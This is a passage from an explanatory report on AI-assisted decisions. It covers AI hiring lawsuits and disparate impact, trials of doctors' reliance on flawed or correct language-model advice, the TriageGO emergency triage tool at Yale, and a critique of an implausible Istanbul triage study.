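Private plaintiffs brought both lawsuits, and the federal government has become much less likely to bring cases like Mobley's. In April 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws. The EEOC had supported Mobley a year earlier, citing guidance on AI in hiring that is no longer available. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that the federal government went further in a June 2026 memo, arguing that disparate-impact enforcement contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination by race and sex.

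Critics of disparate-impact liability argue that it pushes employers to consider race to even out their hiring numbers, which Title VII forbids. Its defenders reply that an employer can avoid liability by showing that it needs the practice causing the disparity, and that a group should not lose jobs to an unnecessary practice. The dispute matters especially for screening software, because applicants can rarely prove that anyone intended a model to discriminate. Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination failed in 2024, and without disparate impact he would have had no federal discrimination claim left.

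The order and the memo change what agencies do, but Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and private plaintiffs can still rely on it. Lin let disparate-impact claims continue in March and again in June 2026. Still, private plaintiffs need a judge's permission to sue as a group and must obtain the vendor's data through the court, while an agency can investigate on its own authority. A change in the EEOC's position could also weaken the age claim, since Lin relied partly on the agency's view in holding that the age discrimination law covers applicants.

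Applicants can also bring claims under state law. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. The most comprehensive federal AI bill under discussion would preserve state rules on AI in employment, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). For Workday, California's law matters most, because Lin's June ruling lets applicants elsewhere in the country use it. That ruling depends on where Workday runs its software, so applicants might not have the same protection against a vendor based in another state.

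## What doctors do when the advice is wrong

Researchers who give doctors a test case usually know the right diagnosis, so they can tell when a doctor follows wrong advice. The experiment with equally good résumés could not show this. In the medical experiments, wrong advice misleads many doctors, including experienced ones and those with training in AI. But doctors also fail to use much of the right advice, and this can lead to more wrong diagnoses than following wrong advice does.

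### Planted errors and AI-trained doctors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual reference sources.

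Half of the doctors got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. The trial's registry entry, MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but identifiable by a trained doctor. Three doctors who did not know which group an answer came from then graded its list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

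Doctors who received correct recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those whose recommendations included planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with correct recommendations and 76.1% with planted errors, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

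These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors did no harm on the other three, doctors scored an average of about 28 points lower on the three flawed cases, and their first choice was right about 37 percentage points less often.

The trial was a hard test of automation bias because the doctors had learned to question a model's output and could choose whether to look at it. Half of the cases contained errors, so a doctor who caught one had reason to check the rest. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT. The averages therefore include some doctors whom the errors could not have misled. However, doctors who take a 20-hour course on AI may be keener on it than their colleagues.

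The trial does not show that flawed advice is worse than none, because no group worked without ChatGPT. Even a doctor who spotted and ignored every planted error would have missed the help that the other group received. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, another randomised trial with AI-trained doctors in Pakistan, reports scores of 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% with only conventional resources. By the same assumption as before, the doctors given planted errors scored roughly 60% on the flawed cases. Much of the fall could be due to lost help, though the comparison is rough because the two trials may have used cases of different difficulty.

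Experiments that include unaided doctors show that wrong advice can make doctors less accurate than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support greatly improved accuracy and incorrect support reduced it to well below the unaided level. Jabbour and colleagues also found that systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

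### Radiologists and a simulated tool

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, found a larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Of the last 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

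At these rates, the inexperienced radiologists would get about 62% of the last 40 mammograms right and the most experienced about 71%. Copying every suggestion would have given 70%, because the tool was wrong three times in ten. Experience protected radiologists from many of the wrong suggestions, but even the most experienced barely did better than the tool. These figures don't include unaided reading, so part of the gap in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions may come from losing the help of a right one. That loss is unlikely to explain the inexperienced radiologists' 19.8% accuracy after wrong suggestions, unless they get only one mammogram in five right when working alone.

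No real software produced the suggestions, and the researchers decided how many suggestions would be wrong and on which images. A real tool tends to fail on images that are hard for software, which may or may not be hard for radiologists. Radiologists who work with a tool for months can also learn where it fails. In a real hospital, the risk of harming a patient and the fear of liability might make radiologists more careful or more deferential than they are in an experiment.

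Results with a real tool are more reassuring. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI-supported reading raised cancer detection and cut the reading workload by 44%. If radiologists had often overlooked cancers because the tool missed them, more cancers should have been diagnosed between screening rounds. The rate of these cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The tool's misses may still have misled radiologists in individual cases, but not often enough to cancel out the benefit.

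An experiment that lasts a few hours also cannot show what happens to doctors' own skills. Sánchez describes a study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI became routine and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over the period may explain part of the drop. If doctors did lose skill, they would be less able to notice a tool's mistakes.

A doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as the software may have reached it independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation but displayed them in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations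 where they could see it and 38.8% of those where they could not.

The doctors therefore made many of the same mistakes without the assistant. The 17-point difference is the better estimate of over-reliance, but it was not statistically significant in this small study. Doctors included the right diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The gain over normal practice would probably be smaller, because the doctors without the assistant could not use any reference sources. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

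### The cost of rejecting right advice

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it 74% and the model alone 92%. Fifty US doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases, which were based on real patients and had never been publicly released. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. After adjustment, access to GPT-4 added 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. The result is compatible with a modest benefit, but not with one that closes most of the gap between doctors without GPT-4 and the model alone.

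The doctors may have failed to use much of GPT-4's advice because they never saw it. When GPT-4 worked alone, it received the whole case and a prompt that the researchers had refined over several attempts. The doctors wrote their own prompts without training, and five of the 25 with access had never used the model before. Goh and colleagues suggest that the prompts explain part of the gap. The trials in Pakistan fit this explanation. Trained doctors with access to a model scored 71.4%, about 11.5 points below the model alone, while those who received correct ready-made recommendations scored 84.9%. GPT-4's score of 92% is itself uncertain because it comes from three runs through the same six cases.

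It is easier to measure how often doctors reject correct advice when they answer alone before seeing the software's answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries this way. The tool, CORA, is a language model that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answer. Over 736 decisions, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

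In 171 decisions the doctor was wrong at first and CORA was right, and the doctor stayed wrong in 61 of them. In another 48 decisions the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong, and the doctor abandoned the right answer in 17. Under-reliance led to more than three times as many wrong answers as over-reliance, mainly because CORA was right far more often than it was wrong. The counts imply that CORA alone was right about 87.5% of the time, roughly five percentage points more often than the doctors who had seen its answers.

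The 17 cases may still matter more to patients than their number suggests. In each one, the patient would have received the right diagnosis if the doctor had not used the software. These cases are only 2.3% of all decisions, but 35% of those in which the doctor could have protected the patient from the tool's mistake.

The more accurate the software is compared with the doctor, the more patients lose when the doctor rejects its advice. A Microsoft study published in Science in October 2026 reports some of the largest differences in accuracy so far. It tested MAI-DxO, a system in which language models act as a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses and choose tests. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, describes how the test works. The doctor or AI starts with a short summary of a case and must ask a separate model for each further finding. The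 score accounts for the cost of tests.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system got 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine right, compared with 36% for doctors who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네*, a Korean news report, that there were 304 very hard cases and that doctors without reference materials got 22% of them right.

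On the emergency cases, the system must have been right about at least 33 of every 100 patients the doctors misdiagnosed. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people who disagreed with a correct AI adopted its answer 34% of the time. If these doctors had seen the system's answers and adopted the correct ones at that rate, about 22 of those 33 patients would still have been misdiagnosed. At 64%, the rate among doctors who used CORA, about 12 would have been.

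The Microsoft study did not test this, because the doctors and the system worked separately. The Korean report also relays an objection that the doctors were internists and generalists, whereas hospitals would give such difficult cases to specialists or teams. This weakens the comparison more for the journal cases than for the emergency cases, since a generalist often sees an emergency patient first. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft plans to study the system with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

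### Explanations and citations

An explanation could help doctors by giving them reasons to accept correct advice and by exposing the flaw in wrong advice. The experiments provide stronger evidence for the first effect.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without advice, and three saw advice from GPT-4 in different formats. The researchers left the model's own mistakes in the advice.

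| Format of the advice | Model's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% confidence interval) | How often radiologists gave the model's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

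Where the last column gives a range, the rate depended on whether the model's explanation was right.

Step-by-step reasoning produced the best results, 7.2 points above those from a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. The last column does not support this well, because radiologists repeated wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it.

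Some of the gain probably came from better advice, since the model was right about one more case in 20 when it reasoned step by step. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this and still found an advantage. But when they kept only the cases that the model got right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant. They point out that this restriction also removes the cases where the model's help made the biggest difference.

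The ranked list did worst, although it resembles the way doctors normally work through possible diagnoses. Radiologists gave the model's first choice in most cases where that choice was wrong. A list of alternatives may look like evidence that somebody has already considered them.

Visual explanations have had similar results. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians' accuracy rose by more than four percentage points when they saw an ordinary model's predictions with explanations, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. When the model was systematically biased, the explanations did not remove the harm to accuracy. This matters for regulation because recent guidance has called for explanations to reduce errors from AI models.

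Citations seem to make advice more persuasive whether it is right or wrong. Chanda and colleagues asked the doctors whether each source that CORA cited supported its answer. When CORA was right and the doctor had been wrong, the doctor adopted its answer in 76.9% of cases with at least one supporting citation and 34.0% of cases without one. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, the doctor kept the right answer in only 34.8% of cases with a supporting citation, compared with 92.0% of cases without one.

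The last two percentages come from 25 and 23 decisions, so the true difference could be much smaller. The doctors also judged the citations after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found it convincing may have read the source more generously, despite instructions to judge the two separately. Researchers would have to add or remove citations at random to measure how much the citation itself persuades doctors.

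Doctors were right to treat supporting citations as a good sign, since CORA correctly answered 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting citation and 65.8% of the others. A hospital that told its doctors to distrust citations would lose correct diagnoses. It would do better to check how often the software's sources support its answers.

### Warnings, order and time

A warning that appears only on doubtful cases could reduce over-reliance without making doctors suspicious of everything. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained doctors. All the doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, with errors planted in the recommendations for three of them. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests,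 along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings were averages from three language models of different families.

Doctors with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The researchers call the warnings a behavioural nudge, a change in presentation that steers people without restricting their choices. But a red light also gives the doctor new information, in effect a second opinion from three other models. The trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from that opinion and how much from drawing attention to a case.

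The warnings would probably help less with mistakes a model makes on its own. People inserted the errors in this trial, so there was little reason to expect the three other models to share them. When ChatGPT misdiagnoses a case on its own, the other models may make the same mistake, and the doctor would then see a green light next to a wrong diagnosis. Hospitals should test such warnings on errors the software actually makes before relying on them.

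Hospitals can also change when doctors see the advice. In research described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgment deferred to it more. However, seeing the AI's advice first does not necessarily make diagnosis worse overall. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested AI as both a first and a second opinion in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Both approaches improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, according to *AI Consilium*, though doctors working with the AI did not reliably do better than the AI alone.

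More time may reduce the size of errors caused by wrong advice without preventing them. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved the estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert dropped an accurate estimate because of inaccurate advice. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger, because experts moved further towards the AI's number, but it did not make such cases more frequent.

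Experts who had more experience or were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI less, while those who felt more confident when using the AI relied on it more. A doctor's confidence in an answer reached with AI is therefore poor evidence that the doctor has checked it.

### Chest pain advice and the patient's race and sex

Advice that is right on average can still help some patients more than others if doctors accept it more readily for them. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, with 50 US doctors and one case of possible heart trouble. Each doctor watched a video of either a white man or a Black woman performing the same script, answered four questions about triage, risk and treatment, and could revise each answer after receiving advice from GPT-4.

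Only 12% of the doctors answered the triage question correctly, choosing a full dose of aspirin and referral to the emergency department. Another 62% would have arranged a stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have sent the patient home with a daily low-dose aspirin and an appointment in a week.

After the advice, average scores rose from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman. Both rose by about 18 points, so the gap between them stayed about the same. If the doctors were biased at first, it was against the white man, contrary to an earlier study with the same videos. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching.

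The result is encouraging about how doctors treat identical advice, but it does not show how they would respond to biased advice. On the first two questions, every doctor saw the same prepared response, whichever patient was in the video. With 25 doctors per patient, the study could also have missed a moderate difference in improvement between the groups. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so doctors may have improved partly because they took a second look.

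The doctors' willingness to change their minds helped because GPT-4 gave the right triage advice in 2023. When the researchers repeated the case with the version of ChatGPT available in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test within two or three days instead. Most of the doctors had given that answer before seeing any advice, so that advice would have confirmed their mistake.

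## A triage recommendation in three emergency departments

Most of the doctors in those experiments worked on written cases, stored images or actors, so nobody waited longer because of their mistakes. Triage nurses at Yale New Haven Health, a US hospital group, have used a tool called TriageGO on real patients since 2021. It recommends an acuity level for each person who arrives. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (2025), Taylor, Chmura and colleagues compared 174,648 visits to three of the group's emergency departments before and after the tool's introduction. Afterwards, nurses recognised more of the patients who needed critical care and sent far more people to the fast track, a separate area for minor cases. Nurses who often agreed with the tool did better than the tool alone, and those who agreed less did worse. Despite this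 difference, the data do not support advising nurses to agree with the tool more often.

### From three risks to one level

TriageGO began at Johns Hopkins, where in 2017 it replaced the Emergency Severity Index, the standard American triage method. Two of its developers recount this history in ACEP Now's *Data Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage* (2023). TriageGO uses a random forest rather than a language model. This older technique averages the results of many decision trees, each of which sorts patients through a series of questions, such as whether the pulse is above a certain rate.

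The developers train a separate model on each hospital's past visits. It uses what nurses already record, namely age, sex, how the patient arrived, the main complaint and vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure, and adds any active medical problems in the patient's file. From these, according to Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, it estimates the chances of three outcomes:

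- critical care, meaning that the patient dies in hospital or goes to intensive care
- emergency surgery, meaning an operation within 12 hours of the decision to admit, transfer or discharge the patient
- admission to the hospital.

The tool recommends level 1 or 2 for patients with a high enough chance of critical care or emergency surgery. For everyone else, it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on their chance of admission.

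| Recommended level | What leads to it | What usually happens to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Chance of critical care or emergency surgery above a threshold | A clinician sees the patient within minutes |
| 3 | Lower chance of both, but a higher chance of admission than at levels 4 and 5 | The patient waits for the main treatment area, often longest of all |
| 4 or 5 | Low chance of all three | The patient goes to the fast track, often without needing a bed |

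The triage level can also determine whether the patient sees a doctor, a nurse practitioner or a physician assistant, according to *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department*, a page from the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ).

The nurse sees the recommended level within seconds, along with a short reason. The software writes the reason by estimating how much each input raised or lowered the patient's risk. A nurse might read that low oxygen and age account for a level 2. The reason describes the model's calculation, so it cannot include anything the model did not receive.

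The nurse can then accept the level or enter another. However, Jeremiah Hinson, one of the developers, says that most hospitals using the tool let nurses move only one level up or down from the recommendation. Brooks reports this in *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy* but doesn't say which hospitals have the limit.

TriageGO also changes what the lower levels mean. Under the Emergency Severity Index, the choice between levels 3, 4 and 5 depends on how many resources, such as blood tests and scans, the nurse expects a patient to need. A man with a kidney stone who needs both but will almost certainly go home would usually get level 3. TriageGO could put him at level 4 because his chance of admission is low. A Johns Hopkins white paper on the tool shows a "targeted acuity distribution", the intended share of patients at each level. A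 rise in patients at levels 4 and 5 is therefore partly a design choice and does not by itself show better judgment.

### Six months before and six months after

Taylor and colleagues compared the 180 days before each department introduced the tool with the 180 days after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
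| Levels 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Recognition of patients who needed critical care | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Median time from arrival to a care area | 12 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Median length of stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

Out of every 1,000 patients who needed critical care, nurses recognised 43 more than before and still missed 169. The share of patients they placed at levels 1 and 2 fell, so the improvement did not come from calling more people urgent. Recognition of patients who needed emergency surgery did not change significantly.

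Of the later visits, 32,300 received level 4 or 5, roughly 10,500 more than at the old rate. Many patients like these had probably been getting too high a level before. In a study of 5.3 million visits to 21 hospitals using the Emergency Severity Index, which Brooks describes, nurses rated 28.9% of patients as more urgent than they were and 3.3% as less urgent. The developers also report that Johns Hopkins increased its use of levels 4 and 5 without added risk to those patients.

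Other changes could explain some of the improvement, because nobody randomised patients, nurses or departments. The departments introduced the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. For a department that started in May 2021, the "before" period covers a pandemic winter and the "after" period a summer and autumn. Patients' illnesses and hospital crowding differ between those seasons. After Taylor and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the improvement in length of stay fell from 19 minutes to about 16.

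The tool could account for roughly half of the growth in visits at most. Levin and colleagues report that visits rose by 9.6% and revenue by $15.4 million, and they attribute the room for extra patients to the gain in efficiency. But if each stay is 5% shorter, a department can treat only about 5% more patients in the same total number of patient-hours, and only if more people were waiting to come. Levin and colleagues estimate that the hospitals' operating margin rose by $12.6 million if most costs are fixed, or by $0.9 million if every visit costs the same.

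The study by Taylor and colleagues is also not independent of the manufacturer. The conglomerate Danaher bought TriageGO in late 2022, while the departments were still introducing it. Hinson, one of the study's authors, helped to develop the tool. *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a related study by Hinson, Levin and colleagues, lists Beckman Coulter, a Danaher company, as an affiliation for Hinson. Hospital records of deaths and intensive care are hard to interpret wishfully, but researchers still choose which outcomes to emphasise and which periods to compare, so an independent team should repeat the analysis.

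### Nurses who agreed and nurses who did not

Nurses recorded whether they agreed with each recommendation. Nurses who often agreed with the tool generally outperformed it, and those who agreed with it less often did worse than the tool on every measure.

One explanation is that following the tool improved nurses' decisions. Another, from Taylor and colleagues as quoted in *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), is that the nurses with high agreement may have been better clinicians. Good nurses agree with an accurate tool more often because both tend to be right. Suppose a tool sorts 80% of patients correctly into urgent and not urgent, and two nurses sort the same patients without looking at it. One nurse is right 90% of the time and the other 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. The first will agree with the tool in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases and the second in 62%.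 As at Yale, the nurse who agrees more is more accurate than the tool and the other is less accurate, but here the tool influenced neither nurse.

Patients could also differ between nurses. A nurse who works mostly at night and sees more confused or intoxicated patients may disagree with the recommendation more often and make more mistakes because the cases are harder.

Whichever explanation is right, the high-agreement nurses must have outperformed the tool when they overrode it, since accepting a recommendation only equals the tool's performance. The low-agreement nurses' overrides must have made their results worse than the tool's. If a hospital pressed all its nurses to agree more, it might improve the low-agreement nurses' results, but it would risk losing the high-agreement nurses' useful overrides.

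Those useful overrides may be rare. In a study of 46,912 visits at Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, nurses correctly predicted whether a patient would be admitted in 81.6% of cases, and a model did so in 85.4%. Combining the nurses' predictions with the model's was no more accurate than using the model alone, according to epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025). But predicting admission is a narrower task than choosing an acuity level, and an average can hide a minority of nurses whose judgment does improve on the model's predictions.

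A trial could separate the explanations if the software produced a recommendation for every patient but showed it only to some nurses. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose a suitable design that randomly assigns some people to see the recommendations throughout, some never to see them, and others to start or stop seeing them at different times. In a triage trial, researchers could use the hidden recommendations to measure how often each nurse agrees with the tool without its influence. If the nurses with high agreement already outperform the tool before seeing its recommendations, their own skill explains the result. If nurses with low agreement improve once they see the recommendations, the tool helps them. Patients would have to go to whichever nurse was free, so that no group got the easier cases.

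The same design can track how the effect changes with use. Suppose the tool raises a nurse's recognition of critical illness by five percentage points on the first day, but only by two after six months. Wang and Baiocchi would call this three-point drop a habituation effect. They would also compare nurses who have just lost the tool with nurses who never had it, to see whether using it has eroded or improved nurses' unaided skill. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of such tools, and only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time.

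Yale could get part of the answer without a trial. The tool uses information that nurses were already recording, so researchers could run it on visits from before its introduction, leaving out any used to train it. They could then check whether the nurses who later agreed with the tool most often had already been making good choices that matched its recommendations.

### Two patients with chest pain

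After the tool's introduction, chest pain became more common among patients at levels 4 and 5. Two fictional patients show what that can mean.

A 23-year-old man has had chest pain since he moved house at the weekend. His vital signs are normal and he has no medical problems. The tool recommends level 4 and the nurse agrees. A physician assistant in the fast track examines him, finds a strained muscle and sends him home within 90 minutes. He might have waited for hours at level 3. He does not know that software helped set his triage level, and he has no reason to challenge the result.

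A 39-year-old woman has sudden chest pain that has spread to her back. She has a tear in the wall of her aorta, the body's main artery, and needs surgery quickly. Her vital signs are still normal. She takes tablets for high blood pressure, but another hospital prescribed them, so her file here is empty. The tool recommends level 4 for her too, with a short reason that lists her normal vital signs and lack of known medical problems.

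The nurse can hear how the pain began and where it moved, which the tool's inputs leave out. If that worries her, she can override the recommendation. But at a hospital that allows a change of only one level, she can raise the woman no higher than level 3, where waits are often longest. To get the woman seen at once, the nurse would have to go outside the system and call a doctor.

Newer software might have made use of the woman's own description. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study in which an OpenAI reasoning model diagnosed patients from a Boston emergency department. The model started with what was known at triage and matched or often outperformed doctors. But the study tested diagnosis, not where to place patients in the queue.

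While she waits, the woman can say that the pain is getting worse and ask someone to look at her again. This is her most useful challenge, and she can make it without knowing about the software. But if the nurse had read the short reason aloud, the woman could have made a better one, because she would have known that "no known medical problems" was wrong. Hinson says that the model can detect when a history is missing and that its prediction is less certain as a result. The patient can supply the history in a few seconds if somebody asks.

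An investigator could later reconstruct what happened from the recommended level, the reason and the nurse's recorded agreement, but the woman could ask for these entries only if she knew they existed. The hospital's statistics might not reveal the mistake. If fast-track staff sent her home and she collapsed and went to a different hospital, the first hospital's data would show a low-acuity patient who was treated quickly. Taylor and colleagues did not follow patients after they left the emergency department, so their results cannot show how often this happened among the people who moved to levels 4 and 5.

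### The Istanbul study and its death rate

Random assignment could avoid many of the problems of a before-and-after comparison. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports a large randomized study at a busy state hospital in Istanbul. Over 23 days in 2024, nurses triaged 6,000 adults with each of three systems: Infermedica, a commercial AI system that asks about symptoms; the Emergency Severity Index; and the Manchester Triage System, a European method that uses flowcharts. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester system (odds ratio 0.39, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.47).

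That result is not plausible. The width of a confidence interval depends mainly on the number of deaths, so it allows a rough estimate of how many there were. With 6,000 patients in each group, about 150 deaths with Infermedica and 375 with the Manchester system fit the reported figures. The standard error of the logarithm of the odds ratio would be

√(1/150 + 1/375 + 1/5,850 + 1/5,625) ≈ 0.098

which gives almost exactly the published interval. On this estimate, one in 16 patients in the Manchester group died before leaving the emergency department. Deaths there are normally well below one in a hundred visits, even counting the most severely ill. This study had excluded patients with unstable vital signs and those who needed immediate life-saving treatment.

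The difference in waiting times is also too small to explain the difference in deaths. Patients waited an average of 15 minutes to see a doctor with Infermedica and 35 minutes with the Manchester system. Seeing a doctor 20 minutes sooner can save a particular patient, but it could hardly prevent more than half of all deaths among people who were stable on arrival.

Other figures raise doubts about the data themselves:

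- Some 20.0% of the Manchester group fell into the "poor" risk category, compared with 9.9% of the Infermedica group. Boğa says that staff applied the same clinical definitions to everyone, so random assignment should have made these shares nearly equal.
- Reviewers checked 300 charts per group for triage errors, but the results give 57, 130 and 162 errors out of 6,000. The reported rate of 0.93% is impossible with 300 charts, because three errors would be 1%.
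- Every satisfaction score in the Infermedica group was between 8 and 10, and every score in the Manchester group was between 6 and 8. Among thousands of emergency patients, somebody usually gives a very low score.

The article calls the study randomised in some places and observational in others, and an ethics committee approved it seven months after data collection ended. Boğa warns against drawing causal conclusions and suggests that enthusiasm for a new system may have improved the staff's work, but that would not explain the number of deaths. Until someone can check the original records, hospitals should not treat this study as evidence that AI triage saves lives.

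The Yale study has limits, but better evidence is scarce. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review, found six studies published between 2020 and 2025, the largest with 22,272 patients. The Yale study is much larger and measures what happened when nurses used a tool in ordinary work.

### What nurses say about their own responsibility

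Radiometer, the Danaher company that markets TriageGO, states in *Study finds that new AI-enabled tool, TriageGO, is associated with improved triage* (2025) that the examining clinician is responsible for the final triage level and must rely primarily on clinical judgment. This is hard to reconcile with a screen that accepts only a one-level change. A nurse who thinks a level 4 patient belongs at level 2 cannot enter that level, but she is still responsible for the level recorded.

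Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 triage nurses at two Shanghai hospitals for *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*. Ten of the nurses had used an AI triage system. One nurse asked who would be responsible if she followed the system strictly and a patient was treated too late. Another said that nurses were willing to trust AI but did not know the logic behind its judgments. Those who had used a system could change the triage level it gave, but they had no clear rules for when to do so.

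Mao and colleagues argue that this uncertainty about responsibility affects junior and senior nurses differently. Junior nurses may follow the system in complex cases because they lack experience, while senior nurses may notice a mistake but hesitate to correct it because they fear a dispute. If so, unclear responsibility discourages the overrides most likely to help patients. The published interview extracts do not directly show either pattern. Head nurses also helped recruit the participants, who may have spoken cautiously as a result.

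When UMass Memorial introduced KATE, a different AI triage tool, nurses feared that managers would use it to monitor and punish them, according to *Facing ED headwinds, UMass Memorial found relief in triage overhaul* in Becker's Hospital Review. The hospital involved the union early, and an executive says support has since grown. A manager could easily calculate how often each nurse agrees with TriageGO and, after the Yale results, might treat a low rate as poor performance. Nurses would then have a reason to accept a triage level they doubted.

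Patient outcomes would be a fairer basis for review. Hinson told Brooks that emergency staff make many quick decisions and very rarely learn what happened to the patients. If a nurse learns that a patient she placed at level 4 went to intensive care the same evening, she can work out what she and the tool both missed. She could not do that from an agreement rate.

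## Two scores that ration care: programme referral and nursing-home coverage

Nurses at UMass Memorial feared that managers would use triage software to punish them. In a lawsuit against the US health insurer UnitedHealth, patients and their families allege a similar use of nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They say the company disciplined and dismissed staff who departed from the tool's estimates. UnitedHealth denies using the tool to refuse care, and the court has not yet decided the case.

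Operators who face no such pressure may still fail to correct a score. At a US hospital in the 2010s, doctors were free to choose patients for a programme of extra care from those identified by a score. Their choices offset only about a tenth of the score's bias against Black patients.

### Why a cost prediction ranked Black patients too low

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied the commercial tool behind that score. The hospital used it to choose patients for a programme that gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied such tools to about 200 million Americans a year. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

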